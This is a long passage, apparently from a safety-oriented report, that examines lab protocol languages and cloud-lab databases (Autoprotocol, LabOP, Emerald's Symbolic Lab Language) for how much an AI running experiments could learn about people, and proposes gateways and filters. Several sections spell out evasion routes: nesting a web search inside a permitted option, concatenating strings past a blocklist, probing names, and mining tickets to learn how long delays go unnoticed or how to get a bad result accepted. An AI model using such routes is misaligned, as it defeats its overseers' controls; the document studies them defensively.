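A language model marks the suspicious passage and proposes the smallest change that would fix it. The system compares the new version with the original to check that the defect is gone and nothing else has changed. If the check fails, the model tries again, for up to 12 rounds. When the available evidence can't settle an ambiguity, the system leaves it for a person to clarify.

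Li and colleagues tested LabCompiler on 2,000 protocols, after introducing one defect into each. Its best version, which could consult lessons from 400 practice examples, identified the type of defect 77.6 per cent of the time. Its repairs scored 54.0 out of 100, where 100 would mean every protocol was fully fixed. On 259 protocols with genuine mistakes, written by student teams for the iGEM synthetic biology competition, the figures were 76.8 per cent and 55.5. Two language models scored the answers, and experts' scores for 30 per cent of the answers were within two points of the models' scores overall.

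Repairs to contradictions scored 72.4, but repairs to vague instructions scored only 35.3. A plausible reason is that the rest of a protocol often shows which of two contradictory steps is right, while only the author may know how much "an appropriate amount" is. A system then has to ask the author or guess what a competent biologist would have meant, and guessing requires some modelling of people. An AI that designs its own experiment and writes it directly as commands avoids this problem because there is no earlier author to interpret. So a protocol language probably does more to reduce the need to model people when the AI composes in it than when the AI uses it to translate human writing.

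Translating a protocol into a structured format can leave some of the original prose in the file. In LabCompiler's first structured version, every operation has a field for the exact words of the protocol that support it. The standardised version, which has only 26 types of action, keeps these excerpts. They make errors easy to trace, but an AI given the structured file also receives much of the original text, even if the person supplying it assumes that the structure has removed the human language.

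Much of the work stays with people. Experts divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work and assigned 267 of them, or 42 per cent, to humans, even with 45 device models to choose from. LabCompiler sent 74.7 per cent of units to a suitable device or, where appropriate, a person, and 63.3 per cent of those meant for machines passed the software checks. Li and colleagues didn't run any of the experiments in a real laboratory.

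Even the students' protocols are tidier than Maria's message, since people who write for strangers leave out favours and Monday deadlines. Commercial kit manuals are tidier still, and GPT-5 translated the 30 that Choi and colleagues used with 99.8 per cent accuracy before any correction. Results like these show how well software can extract the chemistry from a careful document, but not how much information about people it would find in a laboratory's daily correspondence.

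### What comes back

Maria will probably reply. She might ask whether to dilute the albumin in water or saline, or explain that she copied the layout from March because she assumed Daniel wanted to compare the two. If the plate stayed warm for 47 minutes, she might say that someone else was using the plate reader. She might also advise starting at a lower concentration next time because the last two curves flattened at the top.

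With the command, software could check an order before the run begins and reject it if it names no diluent, and a log could give the incubation time as 47 minutes. The AI would get the facts that affect the chemistry without the story about the reader or the theory about Daniel. It would also lose Maria's advice, which may well be the most useful thing she had to say.

No cloud laboratory appears to have published its correspondence with customers. The closest substitute is a record of scientists asking others how they did their experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports on a project to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail to repeat them, so the team sent the original authors draft protocols and lists of questions, and graded the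 replies.

For 26 per cent of the experiments, the authors were extremely helpful. One contacted former colleagues at other institutions and volunteered extra details. For 32 per cent, the authors were no help at all or didn't answer, and some questioned whether repeating experiments was worthwhile. Another author, asked for specifics, replied that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.20 across experiments, so workload explains little of the variation. The correspondence contained many technical details, such as cell densities, but it also showed which scientists were generous and which were defensive.

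These authors were not technicians, and they were answering strangers who might discredit their work. A technician whose employer is paid to run the experiment would presumably answer more openly and less defensively. But the need for questions seems to be general. *Replication After Collins*, an ethnography of psychologists who repeat published studies, found that protocols that had looked clear could be read in several ways once the work began, and that researchers sometimes needed photographs or video calls to settle which was meant. Errington and colleagues had their protocols peer-reviewed before starting, and 67 per cent of the experiments they started still needed changes.

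### Commands that become prose again

A protocol sent to a laboratory in a formal language may be translated into ordinary English after it arrives. *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) presents LabOP, an open format for describing a protocol once and exporting it for technicians or machines. Its example is a calibration that measures the absorbance of four wells of water and four of a silica suspension. From one LabOP file, software produces either a "paper protocol" in ordinary English or instructions in Autoprotocol. A technician who reads "96 well plate" can fetch one, but an Opentrons robot needs the exact brand, so the software picks a suitable plate from the laboratory's inventory.

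A cloud laboratory can also convert an AI's order into instructions for technicians, and the result may look much like the on-screen instructions that The Guardian's reporter saw staff following at Emerald. The AI doesn't see those instructions, so it learns nothing about people from the conversion. But any free text in the order, such as the name of the run, may reach the technician unchanged. An AI that already understood people could use that text to hurry or reassure the technician, and a protocol language with free-text fields wouldn't prevent this.

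Bartley and colleagues also want execution records to be able to include the time, equipment and personnel, and a laboratory could remove the names before returning a record to the AI. A person's judgement is harder to remove when it is part of the experiment. A LabOP protocol can branch on whether a measurement is acceptable, and either software or a person can decide that. If a person decides, the AI may receive only a single bit showing whether the laboratory repeated the measurement. After a few hundred runs, it could compare those bits with the readings and estimate how bad a result has to be before that person rejects it.

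## Autoprotocol read field by field

Autoprotocol, one of the formats that LabOP can produce, leaves less room for a person's judgement during a run. *Wet Lab Accelerator* (Bates, Berliner and colleagues, 2017) describes its operations as always following a linear sequence, so nobody decides partway through whether a reading is good enough to continue. The choice of steps may still hint at what the experiment is for. Any other human-related information in an Autoprotocol file has to be in one of its fields, and there are few enough kinds of field to go through them all.

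### Origin and present use

Transcriptic, which Max Hodak founded in 2012, developed Autoprotocol to control the machines in its own laboratory and later made it an open standard. The laboratory consisted of sterile work-cells, each with a robotic arm that moved plates between instruments such as a liquid handler and a plate reader. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, customers could write a protocol in Python, and software converted it into Autoprotocol. Bates and colleagues list several design goals, including building many protocols from a small set of operations and keeping the result readable for biologists as well as machines. The language was meant for other laboratories too, but Transcriptic was the first to use it.

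Transcriptic merged with 3Scan, an automated microscopy company, in June 2019 and became Strateos. In January 2020, Strateos launched a remote-controlled laboratory with the drug company Eli Lilly, according to Strateos' *News and Media*. In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would focus on designing cloud laboratories at customers' own sites. Mahajan (2026) writes more bluntly in *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* that the company "folded in 2023". According to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*, Lilly has since sold most of its laboratory to Arctoris, a contract research company, and the automation has moved from San Diego to Oxford.

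Anyone can still install the Python library and produce a valid Autoprotocol file, but no laboratory appears to offer the public a way to run one. Private facilities that Strateos helped build may still accept the language. The last release in Autoprotocol's *Changelog* is from April 2023, and by mid-2025 nobody had added code for almost two years, according to Ecosyste.ms' *autoprotocol-python*.

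Researchers still refer to Autoprotocol, though. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* includes it among executable protocol languages. *PRISM* (2026) credits it with extending an idea from automated chemistry to cloud laboratories, but criticises such descriptions as static and poor at checking whether a protocol is physically possible. This section uses Autoprotocol mainly because its documentation is public and its files are simple.

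### A short order, line by line

An Autoprotocol file is a piece of JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. The following order comes from Autoprotocol's documentation, with some fields rearranged to make it easier to read:

```
{
  "refs": {
    "sample_plate_2": {
      "id": "ct1cxae33lkj",
      "store": { "where": "ambient" }
    }
  },
  "instructions": [
    { "op": "seal", "object": "sample_plate_2" },
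    { "op": "incubate", "object": "sample_plate_2",
      "where": "warm_37", "duration": "20:minute",
      "shaking": false }
  ]
}
```

The "refs" part lists the containers, here a single plate that the customer has named "sample_plate_2". The "id" line identifies the physical plate in the customer's inventory, and the "store" line means that the plate should be stored at room temperature after the run. For a fresh plate, the customer would replace the "id" line with "new" and a plate type. To have the plate thrown away after the run, the customer would replace "store" with "discard". The library will not build an order unless it specifies what happens to each container after the run.

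The "instructions" part lists the operations. In each one, "op" is the operation and "object" is the container. The first instruction seals the plate, and the second incubates it at 37 °C for 20 minutes without shaking.

Some orders also include "time_constraints", which limits the gaps between steps. In one example from the documentation, two plates must get their lids within a minute of each other, a requirement the customer would otherwise have to explain to a technician. These limits matter because the laboratory can run instructions out of order, as long as each one waits for the earlier ones it depends on. A customer can also give an ideal gap and choose whether the penalty for missing it grows linearly, quadratically or exponentially.

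### Closed fields

A closed field accepts only values of a kind fixed in advance. Operation names and storage conditions are closed fields. In Autoprotocol's documentation, a container can be stored at one of four temperatures or discarded, so this choice carries at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits. A choice among three kinds of lid carries at most 1.6 bits.

Quantities are closed in a weaker sense. Autoprotocol writes them as a number, a colon and a unit, as in "10:microliter", and the software can check that a duration is a time and not a volume. But the type doesn't limit the number of digits. "10.19580614:microliter" is a valid volume, though no ordinary pipette is that precise, and someone could deliberately use the last eight digits to encode a date of birth. A laboratory can prevent this by rounding to what the instrument can deliver. Some instruments dispense liquid in droplets of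 25 nanolitres, so volumes up to 10 microlitres have 400 possible values, and each volume can carry at most 8.6 bits.

Some fields are limited to a fixed set of values only if the laboratory checks what is entered. For DNA sequencing, Autoprotocol's documentation lists three permitted machines, "miseq", "hiseq" and "nextseq", but the field's type is an ordinary string. Without a validator, it would accept any text, including instructions to laboratory staff.

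DNA sequences are an awkward case for a narrow interface because their alphabet is small but they can be long. Brian Naughton's *Engineering Proteins in the Cloud with Python and Transcriptic* is a tutorial on making bacteria produce green fluorescent protein. One of the short DNA strands he ordered has 39 letters, which can carry 78 bits at 2 bits per letter. Anyone who looks it up in a sequence database can find out which gene he was copying. No schema can hide that purpose, because the order must specify the sequence.

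Naughton also typed 24 of the 39 letters in capitals to show which part matched the gene. He calls this "just cosmetic", and it doesn't change the molecule, but it shows a reader how he thought about the design. Converting every letter to capitals would remove that information.

### Reference fields

A reference field points to something the laboratory has on record. Container identifiers begin with "ct" and come from the inventory of the customer's organisation. Stock chemicals also have identifiers. Naughton's order for 500 microlitres of water uses "rs17gmh5wafm5p" for the water.

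An AI can learn almost nothing from such an identifier unless it can look up the record behind it. Naughton's code looks up the record by sending a container's identifier to Transcriptic, which returns the container's label and the name, properties and volume of each sample inside. The volume is useful for planning the next transfer, because the robots can't reach the last few microlitres in a well. But the same reply includes the label and the properties, which may contain anything that people have typed. A laboratory that wants to keep the AI from learning about people therefore has to filter the records as well as the orders.

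Identifiers also let the AI link runs. If the same tube appears in every experiment on a Monday and never on other days, the AI may infer a weekly routine without learning whose routine it is. If a laboratory assigns identifiers in sequence, the AI can tell which samples are older.

### Open fields

Several Autoprotocol fields are open, meaning they accept whatever text the customer chooses. These include container names and the names of datasets, which go in a field called "dataref". Containers can also have two dictionaries, "properties" and "ctx_properties", in which the customer invents both the headings and the entries. Autoprotocol's documentation describes the two dictionaries in identical words, which gives users little idea of what belongs in either. A reusable protocol also comes with a manifest, a file that specifies how other software should run it and includes a free-text description.

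The values in this table are invented:

| Open field | Harmless value | Revealing value | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container name | "plate_1" | "marta_thesis_plate" | A person and their project |
| "properties" | "pH": "7.4" | "donor": "patient 14, Leeds clinic" | A patient's number and clinic |
| "ctx_properties" | "batch": "3" | "approved_by": "R. Okafor" | Who has authority |
| "dataref" | "absorbance_1" | "rerun_before_board_meeting" | A deadline and who cares about it |
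| Manifest description | "Reads absorbance at 562 nm." | "Checks whether our rival's enzyme works." | A commercial purpose |

The AI chooses the names in its own orders, so it learns something from open fields only when it reads text by other people, which it might find in an inventory, a template or the record of a past run. Templates may be the most common of these. Naughton understood that most of Transcriptic's business came from automating common protocols and that few customers wrote their own in Python. He advises readers to generally rely on a protocol that someone else has already shown to work well with robots. An AI that followed this advice would start from a file that a person had written and described.

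Text in open fields can also spread between containers. The library has an option, off by default, that copies a sample's properties to every well that receives some of it. With the option on, if a technician fills 96 wells from the tube that has the entry about patient 14, all 96 wells get the entry, and deleting it from the tube doesn't remove the copies. Autoprotocol's developers added the option in February 2019. About two weeks later they changed how wells combine properties, so that a new list extends an existing one instead of replacing it. This helps biologists track where a sample came from, but it makes the records harder to filter, because one careless label can turn up in hundreds of places, perhaps mixed with others.

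### Brands, plate standards and well positions

Even if every open field were empty, the language's vocabulary would still contain the names of people and companies. The instruction for making short DNA strands includes comments about what "IDT" allows. IDT is Integrated DNA Technologies, which Naughton calls the largest manufacturer of such strands. Several plate types include a manufacturer's name, such as Corning or Beckman, and sometimes a catalogue number. One sequencing operation is called "SangerSeq", after the biochemist Frederick Sanger, so even the operation name, a closed field, can contain a person's name.

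Plate formats follow the SBS standard, whose initials come from a professional society for drug screening. An AI could infer from this that competing manufacturers agreed on the size of a plate. The documentation also refers repeatedly to the "vendor", meaning the laboratory that runs the order. For example, if a customer doesn't set the delay before a plate reading, Autoprotocol leaves it to the vendor's specifications. If the run record shows the value the vendor chose, the AI learns one of that laboratory's usual settings.

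The library also has a pair of functions called "humanize" and "robotize", which convert the positions of wells. Scientists label the rows of a plate with letters and the columns with numbers, so the top left well is A1. The software counts wells from zero, left to right and then down. A 96-well plate has 12 columns, so the position of a well is

12 × (number of rows above it) + (number of columns to its left)

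B4 has one row of 12 wells above it and three columns to its left, so "robotize" converts it to 12 + 3 = 15, and "humanize" converts 15 back to B4. The function names suggest to an AI that people and machines are suited to different labels for the same well, which is a very harmless fact about human thinking.

These traces seem much less worrying than the open fields. They are the same whoever is on shift, and most of them concern markets and conventions. A system could do little to mislead a reviewer if its only information was that Corning makes plates and that people like letters. A laboratory could replace the brands with neutral codes, but it would have to supply each plate's dimensions and capabilities separately, because the brand currently stands for them.

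### What users typed

The specification permits a great deal that users may never enter, and there is little public evidence on how much they do enter.

Naughton's tutorial includes a fragment of a real order. It puts water into a container called "water" and contains nothing about him. The surrounding code gives his organisation as "hgbrian" and sends his e-mail address and an access token with every request to the inventory. A program that forwarded only the Autoprotocol to an AI would leave out all of these details.

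His naming scheme is less reassuring. A small function prefixes each label with the experiment's name so that labels from different experiments don't clash. Many programmers would do the same, but it means that a single label can reveal which project a container belongs to. The code also checks each well for a property called "ERROR" and, if it finds one, stops and displays the text, so at least one user expected to find problem reports in a dictionary meant for sample properties.

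Naughton wanted to get from an idea to a finished protein without "talking to a human". He nearly managed it, but arranging for the DNA company Twist to ship its product straight to Transcriptic "required some hand-holding", and he had to send the sequence as a spreadsheet. The Autoprotocol files don't include the correspondence this involved.

Another user published an adaptation of the experiment as Benchling's *gibson assembly cloning of sfgpf into e coli*. The command that submits a run takes a project name and a title, both free text, but the public version has only the placeholders "Project Name" and "my run". The user gives more information in the notes beside the protocol. They used less of one ingredient than "Brian's amount" to change the ratio in the mixture, and they think 5 microlitres of the assembled DNA would have been better than 3 because very few colonies grew. An order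 would contain only the volumes, so anyone comparing the two users' orders could see that they disagreed but would have to guess why.

Both users were writing for strangers and had good reason to tidy up first. Bates and colleagues published JSON records of their own runs at Transcriptic, which show names and properties, but those runs were done to demonstrate new software and were not ordinary work. There appears to be no public collection of ordinary customers' orders or inventories. A few thousand container labels from one busy laboratory would be better evidence of real use than all the published examples together.

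### Replacing names with generated identifiers

A laboratory can remove most of the human-related information from open fields by replacing each name with a generated identifier. A program between the laboratory's records and the AI would read "marta_thesis_plate", generate an identifier such as "c_8f21" and save the pair in a lookup table that the AI can't see. When the AI orders an incubation of "c_8f21", the program restores the original name before sending the order to the laboratory. Autoprotocol allows this because the library requires container names to be unique but not meaningful. The program has to replace the headings in the two dictionaries as well as the entries, because a heading such as "approved_by" is informative even without the name beside it.

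The identifiers should be random. If they were computed from names with a public formula, the AI could apply the formula to a list of likely names and look for a match. A random identifier carries no information about Marta, although the AI can still see when it is reused.

Transcriptic's chemical identifiers show how the method works and how it can fail. The source code of Autoprotocol's Python library contains a small lookup table with entries for water and a dye. Water is listed as "rs17gmh5wafm5p", which also appears in Naughton's tutorial. The library and the tutorial are both on the public web, so a language model could well have learned during training what the identifier means. Using new identifiers for each project would avoid this problem and make runs harder to link, but the AI could no longer connect a result with what happened to the same tube in an earlier project.

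The larger loss is scientific, because an AI that sees only "c_8f21" instead of the label "lysozyme, 2 mg/mL, thawed twice" doesn't know what is in the tube. Some of this information can move to closed fields. Autoprotocol added support for describing compounds in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as text, and later for their concentration and solubility. But none of the documented fields is for the number of times a sample has thawed, which may explain a bad result. The laboratory would have to add that field, and it can only add fields for facts that somebody has thought of in advance.

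Somebody also has to decide which words carry scientific information. If "Daniel's buffer" is a recipe that the whole group uses, the program should replace the phrase with the ingredients instead of a random code. HeLa cells, which laboratories all over the world use, are named after Henrietta Lacks, the patient they came from. An AI planning an experiment needs to know that it has HeLa cells because they behave differently from other cells. A filter that deletes every trace of a person would remove this information, but keeping all scientific terms would leave part of Lacks's name in the text.

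People who check the AI's work need the original names. A reviewer who sees an order to use up "c_8f21" can't tell that it is the last sample from a patient who has since died. The program can restore the names for reviewers, but they then have to trust the lookup table. If two entries are swapped, the reviewer will approve an experiment on one tube and the laboratory may perform it on another.

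## Symbolic Lab Language and the records around it

An order in Emerald Cloud Lab's Symbolic Lab Language (SLL) is a line of a computer program, whereas an Autoprotocol order is a data file that does nothing until a laboratory's software reads it. SLL is a specialised extension of the Wolfram Language, according to Wolfram's *Emerald Cloud Lab*, and customers use the same system to write orders, look up old results, manage samples and plot graphs. A single SLL order can be about as narrow as an Autoprotocol order, but an AI that can write one may be able to do much more than place orders.

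### From a function call to a stored experiment

Brian Frezza and D.J. Kleinbaum founded Emerald after finishing their PhDs. The company had worked on SLL for more than a decade when it made the language open source for research use in August 2023. By then, SLL had been used to run more than 600,000 experiments on over 230 instruments (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Emerald Cloud Lab makes Symbolic Lab Language open source for research*). Open-source licences usually allow commercial use, but SLL was released for research use, so anyone planning a product around it should check the licence.

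Emerald Cloud Lab still supports the language. Its *Documentation Center* has a 2026 copyright notice and an address in Austin, Texas. Frezza and Kleinbaum's *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* (2026) is 1,192 pages long.

Each kind of experiment has its own function. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentAbsorbanceKinetics* documents the one for measuring how a sample's absorbance changes over time. Its basic form is `ExperimentAbsorbanceKinetics[Samples]`, and the customer can add options. An AI studying an enzyme that makes a yellow product might use three of the documented options:

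```
ExperimentAbsorbanceKinetics[
  samples,
  Wavelength  -> 405*Nanometer,
  Temperature -> 37*Celsius,
  RunTime     -> 30*Minute
]
```

Most of the other options default to "Automatic", so the software works out their values from the rest of the order, the samples' records and the available equipment. Because this order sets a temperature, the plate will warm in the reader for five minutes before the first measurement. For the blank, a reference well without the sample, the software uses the solvent listed in the sample's record, or purified water if the record lists none. Emerald's application generates the code as customers choose settings on screen, so they don't have to write it themselves (Emerald Cloud Lab's *The Code of Science*).

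A technician like Maria would have filled in such details from experience. Emerald's developers have filled them in beforehand, so the defaults reflect their habits, and an AI could learn some fairly harmless things from them. For example, when an experiment has to determine a concentration, the software usually makes three replicates, the number Meckin's biologists preferred. If a sample's record gives no wavelength, the software sometimes chooses 260 nanometres, at which DNA and RNA absorb strongly, so an AI might guess that the developers often measured DNA and RNA.

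Most options leave little room for extra information. The speed at which the reader injects a liquid must be one of 15 values, which can carry at most 3.9 bits. The exception is "Name", which accepts any text. The software also rejects a name that another protocol already has, so an AI could submit guesses to find out which names are in use. A field the AI fills in can therefore also give it information, though guessing is slow and the check may not cover other customers' protocols.

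The call produces a protocol object, a database record that Emerald's staff and software follow when they run the experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol]* lists one field for the options as the author entered them and another for the final options after the software has filled the gaps. The final options would be enough to repeat the experiment, but an AI with access to a colleague's protocol could also compare the two fields to see which settings the colleague chose and which they left to the software.

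Operators carry out any manual steps. Emerald claims that SLL works by "eliminating interpretation as a source of error" and does away with "golden hands", the scientists whose experiments work when nobody else's do (Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experimental Reproducibility Presents Enormous Challenges*). SLL could plausibly eliminate interpretation from the written method, because 37 °C means the same to everyone. It is harder to accept that SLL does away with golden hands while people still do some of the pipetting. The technician swap would be a good way to test this.

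Emerald also presents SLL as a way to avoid discussion. According to Emerald's *Cloud Case*, the biotechnology company Pragma Bio wanted to avoid an "obligatory consultative layer" between designing a protocol and running it, and is building a library of its methods in SLL. This is marketing, but it suggests customers can place routine orders without much conversation.

### The rest of the Wolfram Language

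Emerald Cloud Lab's *Functions* offers customers SLL and "the full Wolfram Language", whose categories include geography, finance, natural language, and social, cultural and linguistic data. An AI with access to all of this could learn about people without reading any laboratory records.

The functions in Wolfram's *Cultural Data* documentation return data on hundreds of thousands of current and historical people, as well as religions, mythologies, fictional characters and yoga poses. Those in *Linguistic Data* return definitions, synonyms, and current and historical word frequencies.

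Other functions can bring in new text. The Chinese edition of the linguistic guide, Wolfram's *语言数据*, includes WebSearch, WikipediaData and LLMFunction, which sends a prompt to a large language model and returns its answer. An AI with almost no model of human psychology could use LLMFunction to ask how a reviewer would react to a proposal. It would need enough English to write the question, but it could rely on the language model's knowledge of people for the answer.

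It isn't certain that these functions work inside Emerald's system. Emerald offers the full language, which suggests that they do, but several need an internet connection, and LLMFunction generally needs access to an outside model. Emerald may block some of them, and nobody appears to have published a test. A customer could easily test this by calling one function from each category and recording whether it returns data, an error or nothing. Until then, a safety case should assume that the functions work.

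Some of Emerald's own functions also reveal more than an experiment call does. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experiment Tracking And Management* includes QueueTime, which estimates a customer's wait from the facility's recent use and so roughly indicates how busy other customers are. ParseLog extracts information from a record's log fields, some of which contain people's decisions and comments. RequestSupport connects the customer with Emerald's System Diagnostics team, reintroducing the conversation that a protocol language was supposed to replace.

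### From a reading to a name

Emerald keeps its records in a database called Constellation, which Emerald Cloud Lab's *See How It Works* describes as a knowledge graph. Each record has a type that determines its fields, and many fields link to other records. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Types* lists types for samples, instruments and data, but also for teams, bills, quiz questions and video streams from the laboratory.

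An AI could get from an absorbance reading to a person's name in three steps:

1. The record of the reading links to the protocol that produced it (Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Data, AbsorbanceSpectroscopy]*).
2. The protocol links to its author.
3. The author's user record contains their first name, last name and e-mail address (Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[User]*).

The user record also lists the teams that pay for the person's experiments, every protocol they have submitted, their level of expertise with the system, and whether they save their notebook pages by hand or automatically. Inactive accounts stay in the database to preserve authorship, so the AI could also learn about former colleagues.

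Emerald's staff evidently have user records, because the fields for the team members who handle faults link to user records. The index has no type for operators, but it lists one subtype of user, which may well be for staff. User records can also include the results of "qualifications", which are performance checks, and a log of postponed ones with the old and new due dates, the person responsible and a free-text reason. If Emerald uses these fields for operators, an AI could find out who failed a check and what reason someone gave for postponing one.

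The protocol record is more reassuring. Its documented fields include the author, the site and the start and end time of each stage, but there is no field for the operator or for comments. These are only the fields of the general protocol type, though, and its 121 subtypes may add others.

Notebooks contain more about the people who planned the work. A notebook page lists its author and a history of its files, with the date of each change and the user who made it (Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Notebook, Page]*). Emerald Cloud Lab's *Model[Protocol]*, which describes a reusable protocol, includes a free-text field for its "purpose or intent", so an AI could read why somebody wanted an experiment instead of inferring it from the steps.

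Emerald advertises this completeness with the phrase "No data left behind". A record of every sample, calibration and earlier version helps scientists repeat an experiment. But the same links make it harder to keep an AI ignorant about people, so the database's main scientific advantage conflicts with the idea of a narrow interface.

### Troubleshooting tickets and reports

The records most likely to contain detailed human-related information are those about things going wrong. Somebody files a ticket when a protocol, an instrument or the laboratory itself has a problem that Emerald's team must address. A report describes an issue and the steps taken to resolve it, and can link to several tickets. Both have these fields, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Troubleshooting, Ticket]* and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Troubleshooting, Report]*:

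- the person who reported the problem, the team member assigned to it, and the followers who receive updates
- a one-sentence headline and a long description, both free text
- dated comments, each with the name of the user who wrote it
- a log of who assigned the work to whom, and another of who decided that the problem was resolved
- the category of the root cause
- what staff did to make the problem less likely to happen again.

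A report also records whether Emerald gave a refund and who authorised it.

An invented case shows what an AI could learn from such records. Dana, a customer, reports on Monday that her protein has turned cloudy. Sam assigns the ticket to Lee, who comments that the samples probably thawed during shipping and marks the problem resolved. Dana then attaches the courier's temperature log, which shows the box stayed frozen. Lee reopens the ticket, finds that an operator left the plate out during a shift change, and corrects the root cause. On Friday, Ruth approves a refund.

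An AI that reads this learns that Sam can assign work and Ruth can approve spending. It also learns that plates may get forgotten when shifts change, that Lee first blamed something outside the company, and that Dana's complaint had no effect until she produced a temperature log. Replacing the names with random codes would hide who these people are, but the AI would still learn almost everything else.

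An AI could estimate from a few hundred such cases what sort of evidence persuades staff to change their minds. This would help an honest customer, but also a system trying to get a bad result accepted. Two less conspicuous fields could help such a system too. One records who decided whether a problem was worth solving, which shows what faults the staff tolerate. The other marks tickets that a script filed because a protocol had fallen far behind schedule. By comparing those tickets with runs that were only slightly late, the system could estimate how long a delay can last before staff notice it.

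All of this depends on what people enter, which the schema doesn't show. The comment log might contain long arguments or just the word "fixed". If 5 per cent of the 600,000 experiments that SLL had run by August 2023 led to a ticket with 500 characters of free text, the tickets would contain 15 million characters. If only 0.1 per cent did, they would contain 300,000. Either figure is compatible with the schema, and one customer would see only a small part of the total. A random sample of a thousand tickets, with the names removed, would resolve most of the uncertainty. The pages describing these fields date from September 2022, so Emerald may have changed the fields since.

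### Who can read the records

Emerald's own team needs the troubleshooting fields, but customers may not be able to read them. Access seems to depend on notebooks. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[LaboratoryNotebook]* describes administrators who control access, teams of editors who can run new experiments, and teams of viewers who can see all of a notebook's pages and objects. A notebook can also be public, so that any Emerald user and "the scientific community at large" can read it.

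Each ticket and report has a field for the notebook it belongs to. The customer's team can presumably read at least part of a ticket that Emerald files in the customer's notebook, but probably not one that Emerald files in an internal notebook. Emerald could also hide individual fields, such as the comments, from everyone outside the company.

There is some evidence that customers hear about problems. For each notebook, users can choose whether to receive e-mails about troubleshooting, including troubleshooting of other people's experiments. These e-mails might contain a ticket's whole description or only announce that the ticket exists. A customer could find out more by requesting every field of a ticket from one of their own failed runs and noting which fields come back.

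An AI that works through a scientist's account would probably have the same access as the scientist. This is the easiest way to connect an AI to the laboratory, but it is a poor one for this purpose, because the scientist needs to know who is dealing with a problem and the AI may not need to. The AI should have its own account with narrower permissions, or reach the laboratory only through a separate program.

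### A permitted list and a filtered view

That program, or gateway, would need to restrict both the functions the AI can call and the records it can read. The developers would list the permitted functions, and the gateway would reject all others. Emerald's catalogue of experiments is a good starting point, with entries such as ExperimentHPLC, which separates the components of a mixture (Emerald Cloud Lab). The list could also include functions for cancelling a protocol and analysing results. It would leave out web searches, cultural data, LLMFunction and RequestSupport.

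The gateway has to inspect every function in the order, not only the outermost one, before running any of it. The Wolfram Language normally evaluates the inner parts of an expression first, so an AI could put a web search inside the "Name" option of a permitted experiment. The search would run, and its result could become the experiment's name, which the AI could then read.

A list of forbidden functions would be easier to get around than a list of permitted ones, because the language can convert text into code. An AI could join "Wiki" and "pediaData" to form the name of a forbidden function. With a permitted list, the gateway also rejects the function that does the conversion, unless somebody has permitted it by mistake.

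In a safer design, the AI would send the type of experiment, a list of sample identifiers and a value for each option instead of writing Wolfram code. The gateway would check these against the documented limits and build the call itself. The gateway would also name each new experiment, so the AI could not test guesses about existing names. This design would resemble Autoprotocol more than SLL, though the AI would still benefit from Emerald's defaults. The AI would lose the Wolfram Language's mathematics and graphics, but the developers could provide similar tools on a computer with no connection to the internet or the database.

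For the records, the gateway would give the AI a filtered copy of the database. One possible division is:

| Record | What the AI sees | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Readings, units and instrument settings | Links to notebooks |
| Protocol | Final options, samples and the length of each stage | Author, name, original options and clock times |
| Ticket or report | Affected protocol, root-cause category and whether staff have resolved the problem | People, headline, description, comments and refunds |
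| User, team or notebook | Nothing | Everything |

The filter can replace clock times with durations because the chemistry usually depends on how long a plate stayed warm, not on the time of day. It also has to remove links in both directions, because deleting the author from a protocol achieves little if the AI can open that person's user record and find the protocol listed there.

Fields that look alike may need different treatment. Tickets have two fields for the source of a problem, and Emerald's documentation describes them in identical words. One accepts only values from a fixed list of categories, while the other accepts any text. If a filter passed both, a staff comment blaming a colleague by name could reach the AI. The fixed list also needs checking, since a category such as "operator error", if there is one, would show that a person was at fault. The AI might still need that fact,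 because repeating the experiment is more likely to help after a slip than after a design mistake.

Notebook pages have a field for items that the interface should hide, but the record still contains references to those items, so hiding them on screen doesn't necessarily protect them. The filter should therefore copy only the approved fields into a separate record, so that the AI cannot query the original.

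### When an experiment fails

These restrictions cause problems mainly when experiments fail. Suppose the enzyme run shows no reaction in six of its wells. The full ticket records that an air bubble blocked the injector and that the operator noticed it halfway through the plate. In the filtered version, the AI sees only that the cause was an instrument fault, so it doesn't know whether to discard six wells or the whole plate. If the filter had withheld that category too, the AI might have concluded that the enzyme was inactive.

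The AI could request a repeat, but that uses up more of the sample. Arias and Taylor often couldn't explain a failure even with help from Emerald's staff, and an AI that can't read the comments or contact support would presumably do worse.

Emerald could reduce the cost by having staff fill in a structured form after each failure, with fields for the affected wells, the step, the type of fault and its size. "Injector delivered 0 microlitres instead of 20 to wells A1–A6" contains everything the AI needs to know about the bubble. This form would work well for common faults, but not for ones nobody anticipated, such as a strange smell or a residue that appears only on humid days.

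In those cases, a scientist could read the full ticket, discuss it with Emerald and send the AI a short instruction, such as "discard the plate and repeat the run with fresh enzyme". The scientist would have to understand the AI's experiment well enough to decide. That would take time, and could become a bottleneck if the AI ran hundreds of experiments a week. When several runs have failed and a deadline is close, pasting the whole ticket into the AI's input would be much quicker, but the AI would then receive the comments in which staff and customers argue about who was at fault.

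## Documentation and error messages that an AI must read

Even an AI that never sees a troubleshooting ticket must read documentation before its first order to find out which commands exist and what they do. If the laboratory's software rejects the order, the AI must read the error message to find out why. People write most of this text, usually for other people.

### Teaching GPT-4 Emerald's language

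Coscientist, an early AI system for chemistry, had to learn a laboratory's commands from documentation. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which was built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. One copy of GPT-4, the Planner, could use four commands: GOOGLE to search the web, PYTHON to calculate, DOCUMENTATION to look up how equipment works, and EXPERIMENT to run code on that equipment.

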